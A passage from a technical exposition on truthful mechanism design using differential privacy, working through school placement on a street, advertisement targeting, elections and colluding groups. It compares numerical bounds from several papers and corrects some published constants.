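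6√(m(m + 1)^K/n) · √(ln(n/2m)).

Their second picks two neighbouring points at random and builds one school on the left point and the other K − 1 on the right point. There are only m such placements, and they still separate every pair of addresses, so p̃ rises to 1/m. The bound becomes

(6m/√n) · √(ln(n(m + 1)^K/2m²)).

K now appears only inside the logarithm. The last column below uses the second mechanism with the sharper bound. All figures are fractions of the street's length, for m = 10.

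| Schools | Residents | All placements | Neighbouring points | Neighbouring points, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 1 million | above 1 | 0.24 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 100 million | 0.082 | 0.025 | 0.0062 |

A loss above 1 is impossible, so the bound for three schools and all placements is empty.

The other figures should also be compared with what the city can guarantee without asking anyone. If it tosses a coin between building two schools at 0.2 and 0.7 and building them at 0.3 and 0.8, no resident's expected walk is more than 0.25, so the city loses at most 0.25. With a million residents, the theorem's 0.22 is hardly an improvement. With three schools, building at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 leaves nobody more than 0.2 from a school, which is better than the theorem's 0.24. The sharper bound is already useful at a million residents, but the theorem needs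 far more.

Neighbouring points work better because most placements punish very few lies. Suppose a resident at the end of the street claims to live at the next point. With two schools, only 2 of the 121 placements in the uniform draw make her worse off, and they are the same two sites in opposite orders. Her average loss is 0.0017, compared with 0.01 under the second mechanism.

Roth teaches an intermediate version that draws from all pairs of points, about m² of them, and says that a more careful analysis would improve the bound further.

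For two schools, no commitment mechanism can guarantee a larger loss from lying than the one with neighbouring points. Two schools divide the street only at their midpoint, so a placement can separate at most one pair of neighbouring addresses, and the city must spread its probability over all m pairs.

Three schools can divide the street at two places, but Nissim and colleagues build two of the schools on the same point, so the street is divided at only one. If the city instead builds on three consecutive points, five placements are enough to separate all ten pairs. This doubles the guaranteed loss from lying and lowers the sharper bound for a million residents from 0.076 to 0.054.

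The exponential mechanism can also be slow to run, because the planner must calculate a weight for every placement. Two schools require 121 weights, but ten schools require about 26 billion. The planner can reduce this number by counting placements that differ only in order as one, but it still grows quickly with K.

### Mechanisms built for facilities

For one school, the general method fails completely, but the median of the reported addresses is truthful and exactly optimal. Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that, under this rule, no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members.

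One proposed mechanism for two schools builds them at the leftmost and rightmost reported addresses. This is truthful, but if one resident lives at each end of the street and everyone else lives at the midpoint, n − 2 of the n residents walk half the street. The best plan puts one school at the midpoint and the other at either end, so only one person walks that far.

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2010) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Games* that every deterministic truthful mechanism has this kind of weakness. They consider two equal crowds and one resident far away. A mechanism whose total walk is always less than (n − 1)/2 times the minimum must build a school at each crowd when the crowds are far apart. Truthfulness then requires it to keep doing so even when the crowds are almost next to each other, which leaves the distant resident with no school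 nearby.

Their randomized alternative, the Proportional Mechanism, picks a resident uniformly at random and builds the first school at her reported address. It then picks a second resident with probability proportional to her distance from that school and builds the second school at her reported address. The expected total walking distance is at most four times the minimum whenever distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

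To see why it is truthful, fix the first school. Let d be a resident's distance from it, T the sum of everyone's distances and C her expected walk if she is honest. C is at most d, because she can always use the first school. Suppose she reports a point at distance d′ from the first school and x from her home. Her expected walk becomes

(C·T + d′·min(d, x)) / (T + d′ − d).

If d′ is at most d, this is at least C, since the numerator is at least C·T and the denominator is at most T. If d′ is greater than d, she gains only if d′·min(d, x) is less than (d′ − d)·C, which is impossible because the left side is always larger. If the minimum is d, then d is at least C, and d′ is greater than d′ − d. If the minimum is x, then x is at least d′ − d by the triangle inequality, and d′ is greater than C.

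The obvious extension to three schools draws the third resident with probability proportional to her distance from the nearer of the first two schools. Lu and colleagues found that it is not truthful. In their example, a huge crowd lives at 0, 50 people live at 1, four at 100,001 and one at 100,101. The first school almost certainly goes to 0. A resident at 1 then wants a school at 1, and the third school is most likely to go there if the second goes to the four people, because only the resident at 100,101 still competes strongly for it. She makes this more likely by claiming to live with the four, which raises the chance of a school at 1 from 28.892 to 28.895 per cent.

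Dimitris Fotakis and Christos Tzamos removed the problem with a winner-imposing version, in which a resident whose reported address becomes the site of a school must use that school, while everyone else may choose freely. An honest winner loses nothing, since the school is at her own address. The resident at 1 who claims to live at 100,001 now has about a one in five chance of having to walk 100,000, all for a tiny gain.

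*On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (2012) reports that this version is truthful for any number of schools and that its total walk is at most 4K times the minimum. Cheng and Zhou observe in *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) that it penalises an agent only if her lie succeeds. It therefore restricts at most K people, whereas the commitment mechanism restricts everyone whenever the planner runs it.

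### Four times the minimum, or 0.06 more than it

Nissim and colleagues write that their technique gives "much better approximations" than the factor of 4 for two facilities. Whether it does depends on where people live, because their guarantee adds an amount to the minimum, while the factor of 4 multiplies it.

Suppose a million residents live on the street, half at each end. The minimum walk is 0, and the Proportional Mechanism achieves it because it always places the second school at the end that does not have one. The lottery, with the sharper choice of ε and q, runs its commitment mechanism about 3 per cent of the time, which makes the average walk about 0.014. This loss is small, but the lottery has no finite approximation ratio here because the minimum is 0.

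If the residents are spread equally over the 11 points, the best two sites give an average walk of 0.136 and the Proportional Mechanism gives 0.186. This loss of 0.05 does not shrink as the population grows. The lottery guarantees a loss below 0.05 once there are about 1.6 million residents, and a loss of at most 0.0062 at 100 million.

A factor of 4 allows a loss of three times the minimum average walk. The lottery's guarantee is therefore stronger when that minimum is more than a third of the lottery's bound, which for two schools and a million residents means more than about 2 per cent of the street. For three schools, the lottery's guarantee is also stronger when residents are spread evenly, because the minimum average walk is then 0.091, and 12 times this is more than the length of the street.

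The loss can also be trivial even when the ratio is large. Lu and colleagues show that the factor of 4 is exact for their mechanism with an example where nearly everyone lives at one point, one resident lives a tiny distance away and another lives at the far end. If there are 1,000 residents, the tiny distance is one centimetre and the street is one kilometre long, the total walk is about four centimetres instead of one.

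Golomb and Tzamos (2017) argue in *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors* that additive error suits many location problems better than multiplicative error, because it lets a mechanism give up a little when everyone lives close together in order to gain more when they are spread out. However, the additive guarantee depends on the size of the area. An additive error of 0.062 is 62 metres on a one-kilometre street but 6.2 km along a 100 km valley, whereas a factor of 4 is the same for both.

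The multiplicative bounds have changed little since 2010. Lu, Luo and Zhang (2024), in *Design and Characterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Game on a Line*, still list 4 as the best factor for a randomized truthful mechanism with two facilities and 1.045 as the best lower bound. Building at the two outermost addresses gives a factor of n − 2, and Fotakis and Tzamos proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can do better. With three or more facilities, no deterministic truthful mechanism that treats all agents alike has a bounded factor.

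Lu, Luo and Zhang also asked whether a prediction of where people live would help a deterministic mechanism. They found that if the mechanism's approximation factor stays bounded when the prediction is wrong, that factor must grow in proportion to n even when the prediction is perfect.

*Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2025) relaxes truthfulness instead, so that lying can shorten a person's walk by at most a constant factor. Its mechanism takes the two best sites on the line and moves each off the line by a distance inversely proportional to the number of people it serves. The total walking distance stays within a constant factor of the minimum.

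## Agents whose types vary continuously

The general method's bounds for placing schools assume that residents live only at the points of a grid. If they can live anywhere between 0 and 1, the main theorem no longer applies. When a resident misstates her address by a distance x, the school nearest the false address is at most 2x further from her home than her nearest school, so the lie adds at most 2x to her distance from school under any placement. Since x can be arbitrarily small, the gap γ is zero. The separating probability p̃ is also zero if the planner draws uniformly from infinitely many placements. The theorem's bound divides by p̃γ, so it becomes infinite.

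Nissim and colleagues say that their argument does not extend to large type sets in general, but may when a problem has more structure. They extend it to facility location, where a small lie brings only a small gain.

### Linear gains and quadratic losses

When schools can go anywhere on the street, the exponential mechanism gives each placement s a probability density proportional to e^(nεF(t, s)/2), where F is one minus the average walk. If a resident moves her reported address by x, the walk calculated from it changes by at most x under any placement, so F changes by at most x/n. Each placement's density then changes by a factor of at most e^(εx), and Nissim and colleagues conclude that she gains at most 2εx by lying.

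Under a commitment mechanism, the loss from a lie shrinks faster than this. K schools divide the street into the areas they serve, with at most K − 1 boundaries between them. A resident who lies loses nothing unless a boundary falls between the true address and the false one. If the street is split into 1/x stretches of length x, at least one stretch contains a boundary with probability at most (K − 1)x. A resident at one end of that stretch who claims to live at the other loses at most 2x, and only if the stretch contains a boundary. So whatever distribution the planner uses, the average loss from some lies of size x is at most 2(K − 1)x².

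Nissim and colleagues' commitment mechanism comes close to this limit. The planner first picks a random whole number X between 1 and m̄ and sets the distance between two sites to 1/2^X. As on the grid, the planner then picks the left site at random, builds one school there, and builds the other K − 1 at the right site.

Suppose a resident lies by more than 1/2^(m̄−1). One of the m̄ possible spacings is between x/4 and x/2, and the planner picks it with probability 1/m̄. With this spacing, the probability is at least x/2 that both sites fall between her true address and her false one. She must then use the further school, which adds at least x/4 to her walk. Multiplying the three numbers gives an expected loss of at least

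x²/(8m̄).

For example, if she lives at 0.6 and claims to live at 0.4, the appropriate spacing between the schools is 1/16. If the left school falls between 0.4 and 0.5, both schools are between her real and claimed addresses, and the lie adds 1/16 to her walk.

If the planner runs this mechanism with probability q and the exponential mechanism otherwise, a resident who lies by x gains less than they lose whenever q·x²/(8m̄) is at least 2εx, or equivalently, x is at least 16εm̄/q. Nissim and colleagues set q = 16εm̄·2^m̄. A resident then does strictly better by telling the truth than by lying by more than 1/2^(m̄−1), whatever the others report.

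Agents can still gain from small lies. In Xiao's example, where a resident at 0.6 gains by claiming to live at 0.8, the exponential mechanism also rewards a slight exaggeration, in proportion to its size. With two or more schools, the punishment is proportional to the square of the exaggeration, so a small enough exaggeration can leave the resident better off than telling the truth. The planner therefore cannot expect exact honesty, but can limit how far reports stray from the truth.

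### How accurate the planner can be

The planner loses value in three ways. If every report is within δ of the truth, the false addresses lower F by at most 2δ, because they change the average walk for any placement by at most δ, and the best average walk by at most δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the commitment mechanism loses at most q, which must be about ε/δ to deter lies larger than δ, and the exponential mechanism loses about 1/(nε). The total loss is smallest when the three parts are about equal, which requires δ to be about n^(−1/3) and ε to be about n^(−2/3). With finitely many types, the loss from δ disappears and the total is of order n^(−1/2), again ignoring logarithms.

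The exponential mechanism's loss stays small even with infinitely many placements, because many placements are nearly optimal. Moving each school at most α from its best site lengthens the average walk by at most α. The placements within this distance make up at least a fraction α^K of all placements. Any placement worse than the best by more than 2α has a weight smaller than theirs by a factor of at least e^(nεα/2). Once α is of order K·ln(nε)/(nε), this difference in weight more than makes up for the small fraction of placements that are nearly optimal.

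With ε = √(K + 1)/n^(2/3) and a suitable m̄, Nissim and colleagues prove that for large enough n the lottery implements F with an error of at most

32√(K + 1) · n^(−1/3) · ln n.

The solution concept is *implementation in undominated strategies*, which requires the expected value of F to be within the stated error of its maximum, whatever types the agents have and whichever undominated strategies they play.

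For two schools and a million residents, this bound is 7.7 times the length of the street, so it is vacuous. The mechanism does not exist at that size, because the formula for m̄ gives a value of at least 1 only from about four million residents. The bound falls below the length of the street at about 1.6 billion residents, but even then a city can do better without asking anyone. Golomb and Tzamos show that if it tosses a coin between building schools at 0 and 2/3 and building them at 1/3 and 1, every resident's expected walk is exactly 1/6 of the street. The theorem's bound does not fall below 1/6 until there are about 750 billion residents.

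The city can reach this rate with a single spacing. It accepts only addresses that are multiples of 1/m, builds only at those points, and runs the earlier commitment mechanism with neighbouring points. A resident who lives between two points can report either of them, or a point k steps further away. Reporting the further point gains her at most εk/m under the exponential mechanism. Under the commitment mechanism, it makes k of the m placements send her one step too far, so she loses k/m² on average. If the city sets q = εm, the further report is strictly worse than the nearby one, whatever the others do.

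All undominated reports are then within 1/m of the truth. With the best choice of ε, the total loss is at most

2/m + 2√(2Km·ln(m + 1)/n).

The table compares the two bounds for two schools, choosing the best m for each population.

| Residents | Lies that Nissim and colleagues' mechanism rules out | Their bound | Bound with rounded addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | mechanism undefined | 7.7 | 0.096 |
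| 100 million | more than 1/2 of the street | 2.2 | 0.023 |
| 10 billion | more than 1/8 | 0.59 | 0.0053 |
| 1 trillion | more than 1/32 | 0.15 | 0.0012 |

The theorem's rate is therefore sound, but the method can perform much better than the theorem's constants imply. With rounded addresses, the city does better than the coin toss once it has about 170,000 residents.

Both mechanisms need the power to assign residents to schools. Golomb and Tzamos study exactly truthful mechanisms that let residents choose their school, and show that a larger population does not allow a smaller error. Suppose such a mechanism had an error of e with five million residents. A town of five could use the same mechanism by counting each report a million times, and its error would also be e. Nobody would gain by lying, because a false report would have the same effect as a million residents at one address changing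 their reports one after another, and none of these changes could help someone living there.

Exact optimisation can give people a reason to lie even in a town of five. If three people live at 0.5, one at 0.2 and one at 0.75, the best plan for two schools puts them at 0.2 and 0.5. But the resident at 0.75 can get a school at 0.85, which is closer, by claiming to live there. If truthful mechanisms could come arbitrarily close to the optimum for five people, no such lie could help. Some loss must therefore remain whenever the number of people is a multiple of five, however large.

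### What undominated strategies ask of agents

A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. Implementation in undominated strategies assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies. Unlike in an ex-post Nash equilibrium, an agent doesn't need to expect the others to be honest or even rational.

The planner's guarantee is also stronger in that it covers every combination of undominated strategies, whereas for ex-post Nash equilibrium only one equilibrium has to be good, as in the swimming pool example.

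This guarantee may not cover every Nash equilibrium, because an agent in equilibrium can use a dominated strategy if it does as well as the strategy that dominates it against what the others play. *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* defines an undominated Nash equilibrium, which excludes such strategies. Here the guarantee covers every Nash equilibrium anyway, since a large lie about an address is strictly worse whatever the others report.

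The planner gives up predicting exactly what agents will do. Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov (2009), in *Single-Value Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, apply implementation in undominated strategies to auctions of bundles of goods. A bidder who is losing can either raise her bid or narrow down the bundle she wants, and neither choice is always better. They prove that the auction performs well whichever she chooses, though she may regret her choice afterwards. Similarly, a resident choosing between two nearby addresses has no choice that is always better, and may regret the one she makes.

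Implementation in undominated strategies can be too permissive if the planner may use any game. Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, showed that under a mild condition on preferences, a planner can implement any rule that lists acceptable outcomes for each vector of types. The proof uses games that reward whoever announces the highest integer. A higher announcement always dominates a lower one, so no announcement is undominated, and the planner can use this to eliminate unwanted strategies. Jackson proposed allowing only *bounded* mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated strategy.

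The mechanisms for schools are bounded. With rounded addresses there are finitely many possible reports, so there can be no endless chain of ever better reports. In Nissim and colleagues' version, reports lie between 0 and 1 inclusive and a resident's expected utility changes continuously with her report, so any such chain has a limit that is at least as good as every report in it.

Jackson also found that if a rule accepts only one outcome for each vector of types, a bounded mechanism can implement it in undominated strategies only if the rule is already truthful. Undominated strategies therefore help only a planner who will accept several outcomes, such as one who wants F to be close to its maximum and accepts any outcome that is good enough. A result by Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*, also relies on accepting several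 outcomes. They proved that a bounded mechanism can guarantee an outcome that cannot be changed to help some agents without hurting others.

Finding the best mechanism is harder with undominated strategies than with dominant strategies, because the revelation principle fails. In *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation*, Carroll (2014) explains that if the planner removes a strategy that one agent never uses, another agent's dominated strategy may become undominated. He proves that even with two agents who each have two types, there is no limit on how many strategies a rule may need. A planner who asks only for addresses may therefore miss a better mechanism that asks for something else.

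### Choosing advertisements

*Segmentation, Incentives and Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2017) extends the approach to a firm that wants to show different advertisements to different consumers. Consumers can influence the data the firm collects, for example by refusing cookies or giving false answers on a registration form. Imposition is easier to justify here than with schools, because the firm already decides which advertisement each consumer sees.

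Each of N consumers has I attributes, such as age or how often she visits a website, each measured from 0 to 1. Her type is a point in an I-dimensional cube. The firm can produce K advertisements, each represented by the type of consumer it suits best, which is also a point in the cube. The distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences in their attributes.

A consumer at distance x from the advertisement she sees clicks on it with probability P(x), and her utility is V(x). Both functions fall as x grows, because consumers regard ill-fitting advertisements as spam. The firm wants to maximise F, the average click probability. Two constants describe how strongly distance matters:

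- P changes by at most B times any change in distance, so a slightly worse fit cannot greatly reduce clicks.
- V changes by at least c times any change in distance, so consumers always mind a worse fit.

The firm needs to know only a lower limit on c, not V. To simplify the formulas, the paper raises B if necessary until 1/B can replace c.

The firm runs one of two mechanisms, and both show each consumer the advertisement that best fits her report. The exponential mechanism, which the paper calls a quantal response mechanism, draws K advertisements with density proportional to e^(NεF). A consumer who misreports by a distance x gains at most 4εBx.

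The other mechanism is a commitment mechanism, which the paper calls oblivious. It picks one attribute at random and a random spacing, as with the schools. It then produces two advertisements that differ only in that attribute, by one step of the chosen spacing, and sets all the other attributes to zero. The other attributes add the same amount to a consumer's distance from both advertisements, so only her report of the chosen attribute determines which one she sees. The paper's lower limit on the expected loss from a lie of size x, for lies of at least 1/2^(m̄−1), is

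x²/(8m̄I²B).

The factor I² arises because the firm tests only one attribute at a time and a consumer may spread her lie over all of them.

The rest follows the argument for schools. With ε = N^(−2/3), 2^m̄ close to N^(1/3)/ln N and q = 32B²I²εm̄·2^m̄, large lies are dominated, and the lottery implements F in undominated strategies with an error of at most κ·ln N/N^(1/3) for large enough N, where

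κ = 32B²I² + 2 + 3(K + 2).

Some constants in the proof need correcting. The proof measures the set of nearly optimal advertisements as if each had a single attribute, so the term 3(K + 2) should be about 3(IK + 2). It also overstates the punishment for lying by a small factor. As with schools, the mechanism needs at least two advertisements. None of this affects the rate.

The number of attributes, I, matters more. V can fall by at most 1 over distances from 0 to I, so c is at most 1/I and B must be at least I. This makes the first term of κ at least 32I⁴. With one attribute, two advertisements and B = 1, κ is 46, and the bound for a trillion consumers is 0.13. With two attributes, κ is at least 526, and the bound for a trillion consumers is above 1. With ten attributes, the bound is meaningless below roughly 4 × 10²¹ consumers. The theorem shows that the loss vanishes as the number of consumers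 grows, but it gives no guarantee for any actual firm with a detailed profile of its customers.

The firm can reduce its risk by preparing both sets of advertisements and tossing the coin separately for each consumer. Only a small share of consumers then see the random advertisements, whereas a single toss would occasionally show them to everyone. This requires K + 2 advertisements instead of K. Nissim and colleagues also acknowledge that the exponential mechanism is hard to compute, though here too another mechanism with the same guarantees could replace it.

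As they did for pricing, they ask whether the firm could drop either half of the lottery. Suppose first that it replaces the exponential mechanism with the exact optimum for the reports. There are two advertisements and twelve million consumers with one attribute: one million at 0, one million at 0.6 and ten million at 1. Click probability and utility are both 1 − x². If everyone is honest, the best advertisements are at 0 and about 0.964, so consumers at 0.6 see one that is 0.364 away. If they all report about 0.574 instead, grouping them with the consumers at 0 becomes as good as grouping them with those at 1. A suitable tie-breaking rule then puts their advertisement at 0.287, which is only 0.313 away. None of them wants to report a higher value, because the optimum would then group them with the consumers at 1 again.

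The firm loses only about 0.003 clicks per consumer, but this loss does not shrink as the population grows. This utility function does not quite satisfy the condition on c, because a tiny misfit barely lowers a consumer's utility. Still, a group again exploits a jump in the optimum, as the buyers did in the pricing example.

The paper's example of why the oblivious mechanism is needed is less convincing. Half the consumers are at 0 and half at 0.5, and the firm produces one advertisement. Those at 0.5 report 1, which moves the advertisement from about 0.25 to about 0.5. The exponential mechanism alone fails here, but with a single advertisement the oblivious mechanism could not have punished anyone. The earlier example, in which all buyers report the low value, shows both how the exponential mechanism fails and how adding the oblivious mechanism fixes it.

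The lottery also protects consumers' privacy to some extent, because the choice of advertisements is 2ε-differentially private. Adding the oblivious mechanism does not weaken this guarantee. For a million consumers, 2ε is 0.0002, so someone who sees only the K advertisements learns almost nothing about any one person.

The advertisement a consumer sees can reveal much more, just as an imposed school can. Nissim and colleagues assume that the firm keeps secret which advertisement each consumer sees, and say they cannot guarantee privacy otherwise.

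## Objectives and settings the method does not cover

The method works for schools, prices and advertisements because no single report changes the objective much, agents react to the chosen alternative, and there are few alternatives compared with the number of agents. Some decisions lack one of these features. Others have all of them but may require more than the planner or the agents can do.

### When one agent matters a great deal

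Nissim and colleagues give the example of a seller with a single item. If every buyer values it at 0, the highest possible revenue is 0, but if one buyer's value changes to 1, the highest possible revenue rises to 1. At a price of 1, that buyer's report changes F by 1, so d is at least n and no population is large enough for the theorem to apply. The exponential mechanism gives a price the weight e^(εF/2), so with ε = 0.01 the best price is barely more likely to be chosen than the worst.

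No other truthful mechanism can do well for every vector of types. Suppose one buyer's value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and everyone else values the item at 0. By the earlier argument about a digital good, a truthful mechanism that never charges an honest buyer more than her value earns at most 0.5 on average. A seller who knew the buyer's value would earn 0.75 on average. For at least one of the two values, the mechanism therefore earns at least 0.25 less than that seller, however many other buyers there are.

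Nissim and colleagues reply that an objective this sensitive would also be vulnerable to small faults, such as a noisy communication channel. That vulnerability is a good reason to avoid an objective that depends on whether the number of satisfied agents is odd or even, but someone selling a painting does depend on one buyer.

They also point out that such jumps are rare. If buyers' values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, one report typically changes the maximum revenue by an amount of order 1/n. They suggest that a mechanism based on smooth sensitivity, which adapts its noise to the actual data, might exploit this. They leave the idea to future work, and there seems to be no published mechanism that carries it through. Such a mechanism could succeed only for typical values, because the example above rules out a guarantee for all of them. For typical values the seller already has a simple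 truthful option, selling to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. With uniform values this earns (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, only 1/(n + 1) less than the average highest value.

Moderate sensitivity is less of a problem, because the theorem's bound still tends to zero if d grows more slowly than the population n. For instance, if each report affects a neighbourhood of √n people, the loss is of order n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms.

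Even with a small d, the planner may care about the loss as a proportion of the minimum cost. Suppose each facility costs money to open and the planner wants to minimise opening costs plus total travel. Esencayi, Gaboardi and colleagues, in *Facility Location Problem in Differential Privacy Model Revisited*, cite a proof that any 1-differentially private rule that publishes the open sites can exceed the minimum cost by a factor of order √m, where m is the number of possible sites. The planner should open a facility in a remote village if one person lives there and not if nobody does, but a private rule must open one with similar probability in both cases. One long journey adds almost nothing to the average over a large population, so a rule can meet an additive guarantee and still have this problem. Esencayi and colleagues publish a longer list of possible sites and open only those that somebody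 uses, which reduces the factor to order (log m)/ε.

### Elections

In a plain election γ is 0, so the commitment mechanism cannot penalize lying. If a planner replaces it with a random dictator, a voter drawn at random whose ballot decides the result, a lie lowers a voter's expected utility by at most 1/n, since it matters only if the planner draws her ballot. The condition for the lottery to be truthful becomes q/n ≥ 2ε. Since q is at most 1, nε can be at most 1/2.

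This makes the exponential mechanism almost useless. Let F be the share of voters who get their first choice, so that d = 1. The mechanism gives each candidate the weight e^(nεF/2), so no candidate can be more than e^(1/4), or about 1.28, times as likely as another. If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of voters rank the three candidates first, the mechanism picks them with probabilities of about 35, 33 and 32 per cent. On average, 33.7 per cent of voters get their first choice, compared with 38 per cent under the random dictator alone. Adding voters does not help, because the limit on nε stays the same.

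Roth's sharper condition allows nε to be as large as q/(1 − q), which is large only when q, the probability of running the random dictator, is close to 1. To make the leading candidate ten times as likely as the second, the planner needs nε ≈ 23, so must run the random dictator about 96 per cent of the time.

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, instead accept that voters may gain up to ε by lying. They start from any deterministic voting rule, such as electing the candidate with the most first choices. A candidate's distance from victory is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for her to win under that rule. With k candidates, their random rule gives each candidate the weight

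1 − ξ·distance, or 0 if this is negative, where ξ = ε/(k(k + 1 + ε)).

One ballot changes any distance by at most 1, and therefore any weight by at most ξ. Birrell and Pass show that each candidate's probability then changes by at most ε/k, so no voter gains more than ε by lying. A candidate whose distance is at least 1/ξ, roughly k(k + 1)/ε ballots, cannot win. This is about k(k + 1)/(nε) of the electorate, a share that goes to zero as n grows if ε shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

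Birrell and Pass give an example with 100 million voters, three candidates and an ε of 0.001. Their rule never elects a candidate who would need more than about 12,000 changed ballots to win. They conclude that a lead of 12,500 votes guarantees the right result. One changed ballot can cut a lead by two, so their bound requires a lead of about 24,000. But their proof also overstates a voter's possible gain by a factor of two, and correcting both errors brings the required lead back to about 12,000.

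Exactly truthful rules have much weaker approximation guarantees. In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Ariel Procaccia designed exactly truthful random rules that approximate score-based ones. According to Birrell and Pass, with four candidates his version of plurality guarantees only that the elected candidate's expected number of first choices is at least two thirds of the plurality winner's.

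Birrell and Pass's rule is not differentially private, because it gives some candidates no chance of winning, which differential privacy forbids. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (2022) proves that, as a result, no differentially private rule can always elect a candidate who would beat every other one head to head, or always avoid electing a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate.

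Birrell and Pass prove that, with three candidates and ε = 0.05, no approximately truthful rule can choose the same winner as a non-dictatorial rule with probability 70 per cent for every set of ballots. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, under any such non-dictatorial rule, some voter can improve the result by lying for at least one set of ballots. A random rule that usually chooses the same winner gives her most of that gain.

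They also state that if ε is below 1/(nk³), only the lotteries in Gibbard's 1977 theorem are approximately truthful. To punish misreporting, their proof adds a small chance that one random voter's ballot decides the result, with higher-ranked candidates more likely to win. This is meant to make the rule exactly truthful, so that Gibbard's theorem applies. But they calculate the punishment only for voters whose utilities are evenly spaced, while the theorem requires truthfulness for every utility function. A voter who is almost indifferent between two candidates loses almost nothing by swapping them, so this step needs a further argument.

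Weakening exact truthfulness in other ways has not helped much. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) considers random rules that treat all voters alike, are truthful in a weak sense, and satisfy a weak unanimity requirement up to an error of ε. It proves that such a rule elects each candidate with a probability within order ε of her share of first choices, which is her probability of winning under a random dictator. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion when voters believe the others' rankings are independent draws from one distribution.

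### Too many alternatives

If the commitment mechanism draws uniformly, p̃ is 1/|S| and the theorem's bound becomes

6√(d|S|/(γn)) · √(ln(nγ/2d)).

The bound goes to zero as the number of agents n grows only if the number of alternatives |S| grows more slowly than n/ln n. With a million agents and d = γ = 1, the bound is 0.22 for 100 alternatives and above 1 for 10,000.

A better draw can make p̃ independent of |S|, so that |S| appears only inside the logarithm. In the earlier example, a seller sets one of 21 prices for each of three digital goods, and a uniform draw gave a useless bound even with a million buyers. If a buyer's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it, any two different types differ in their value for at least one good, and a price between those two values separates them whatever the other goods cost. The seller can therefore draw one price and charge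 it for all three goods, which requires only 21 price lists. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is 1/60 and the sharper bound falls to 0.30.

With such a draw, |S| can grow almost exponentially in n. If |S| = e^(√n), the loss is of order n^(−1/4). Nissim and colleagues write that |S| can be as high as an exponential function of n, but if |S| = e^(cn) for a constant c, the bound does not vanish.

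A different selection rule would not remove the logarithm. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, consider any rule that turns a list of values into probabilities of choosing each item and whose expected value is always within δ of the best. They prove that, for some lists, changing each value by at most x can change the probabilities by a total of order x·ln|S|/δ. One agent can change every value of F by d/n, so her influence can be of order d·ln|S|/(nδ).

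This excludes matchings, where each alternative lists who gets what. There are 1,000! ways to match 1,000 students to 1,000 places, and ln(1,000!) is about 5,900. The exponential mechanism's bound on the loss, (2d/nε)·ln|S|, is then about 12/ε, which is too large to be useful for any reasonable ε. Nissim and colleagues also mention auctions with half as many goods as bidders. There are almost 2ⁿ ways to choose the winners, so the bound is about 1.4/ε.

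The loss in the auction comes from differential privacy itself, not just from a loose bound. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the choice of winners is differentially private, a bidder is at most e^ε times as likely to win with a report of 1 as with a report of 0. With ε = 0.01, bidders with value 1 therefore win at most 50.25 per cent of the time on average, and about half the possible value is lost. To do better, the planner needs a weaker form of privacy that lets a report strongly affect the agent's own allocation.

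Even if the guarantee is good, drawing from the exponential mechanism may be slow, since ten schools require about 26 billion weights. Birrell and Pass prove that their voting rule takes polynomial time if it treats voters alike and the number of candidates is fixed. But their method checks every possible tally of ballots by ranking, and their bound on the number of tallies is 10⁴⁸ for three candidates and 100 million voters. For rules that count only first choices, the planner can calculate the distances directly from the totals.

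### Groups that lie together

The lottery makes honesty best for each agent acting alone, but agents who lie together can gain more. Under the exponential mechanism, each of k such agents can gain up to about kε. Under the commitment mechanism, each still loses at least p̃γ on average if reactions are private. With the theorem's q = 2ε/(p̃γ), the expected punishment is at least 2ε, which is guaranteed to deter pairs but not groups of three. Roth's smaller q is guaranteed to deter only single agents.

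A group may need to be much larger to profit from lying, as in the pricing example with values 0.5 + μ and 1 + μ. With 10,000 buyers, μ = 0.1 and a commitment mechanism that tosses a coin between the two prices, the theorem's formulas give ε ≈ 0.0056 and q ≈ 0.22. A high-value buyer who lies then loses 0.011 on average through the commitment mechanism. If exactly half the buyers have the high value, a group needs 42 liars to profit. If all of them do, it needs about 3,740, because a smaller group hardly affects the price.

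The lottery can still fail if all the buyers lie together. If all 10,000 high-value buyers report the low value, the exponential mechanism almost always charges 0.5 instead of 1. Each buyer gains about 0.39 on average, which is 35 times the punishment. To make this unprofitable, the seller would have to run the commitment mechanism 91 per cent of the time.

The lottery does make such an agreement harder to maintain. Under the exponential mechanism alone, lying is each buyer's best strategy anyway, so the group doesn't need to enforce the agreement. Under the lottery, each member can gain 0.011 by secretly reporting honestly, or about £1.10 if the higher price is £100. The agreement may therefore fail if the group cannot check its members' reports.

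The planner can also run the commitment mechanism more often. To deter groups of k, it is enough that q·p̃γ is at least kε. After choosing the best ε for this condition, the loss is at most

2√(2kd·ln|S|/(p̃γn)),

which is the earlier guarantee for a population of n/k. For 100,000 retraining candidates and groups of ten, the bound rises from 0.028 to 0.089. The same condition deters groups whose members compensate one another, provided that k counts everyone who shares the gain, including those who report honestly.

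Protecting against groups reduces accuracy more in Birrell and Pass's elections, where the allowed distance from victory grows with the square of the group's size. If no group of ten may gain more than 0.001 in total, the 12,000 ballots in their example become 1.2 million.

### Carrying out a bad draw

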